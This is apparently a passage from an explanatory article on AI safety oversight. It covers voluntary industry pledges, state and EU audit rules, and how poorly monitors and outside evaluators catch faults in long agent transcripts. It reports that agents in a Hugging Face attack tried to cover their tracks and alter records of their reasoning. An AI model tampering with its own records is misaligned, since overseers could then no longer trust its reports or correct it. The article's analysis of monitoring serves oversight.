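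The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator who would assess their safety practices. The assessment would therefore mainly check the companies' procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its agents and reviews the transcripts its monitor flags without knowing how many dangerous ones the monitor misses.

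Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but it is too infrequent to test the safety claim for each release. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 between May and July 2026.

California requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, which let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. The state also has laws about AI auditors. These may make auditors' verdicts more trustworthy, but they don't ensure that a safety claim is audited unless someone is required to commission the audit.

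The EU's AI Act comes closest to testing the claim. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, but doesn't require the office to do this before each release. The Act also recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators, as NPR notes. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to send the AI Office safety reports on their models, but they write these reports themselves.

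The state requirements may not last. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz says that it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and that it would have overridden much state law. If Congress passed something similar, Illinois's audits might never begin.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how many planted faults got past both their monitors and their human reviewers, which would directly test one part of a safety claim. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how often screeners notice them, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

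### The same long transcripts

Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest, but they have no better way of reading long transcripts than developers do. METR's six embedded employees could read about 1,440 transcripts a week if they did nothing else and spent ten minutes on each. That is far more than the 50 or so that Anthropic's own reviewers read, but only 1.4% of the roughly 100,000 that its monitor flags.

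So outsiders also need AI to do most of the reading, and judge models often make the same mistakes as one another. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. If an agent succeeds, an independent evaluator will read the same altered record as the developer.

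Like developers, outsiders can refute a safety claim much more easily than they can support one. Two people found holes in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless we know how often the judge model detects real faults. Outside evaluators are more likely to report that rate honestly because they are independent, but they first have to measure it on long transcripts with known faults.
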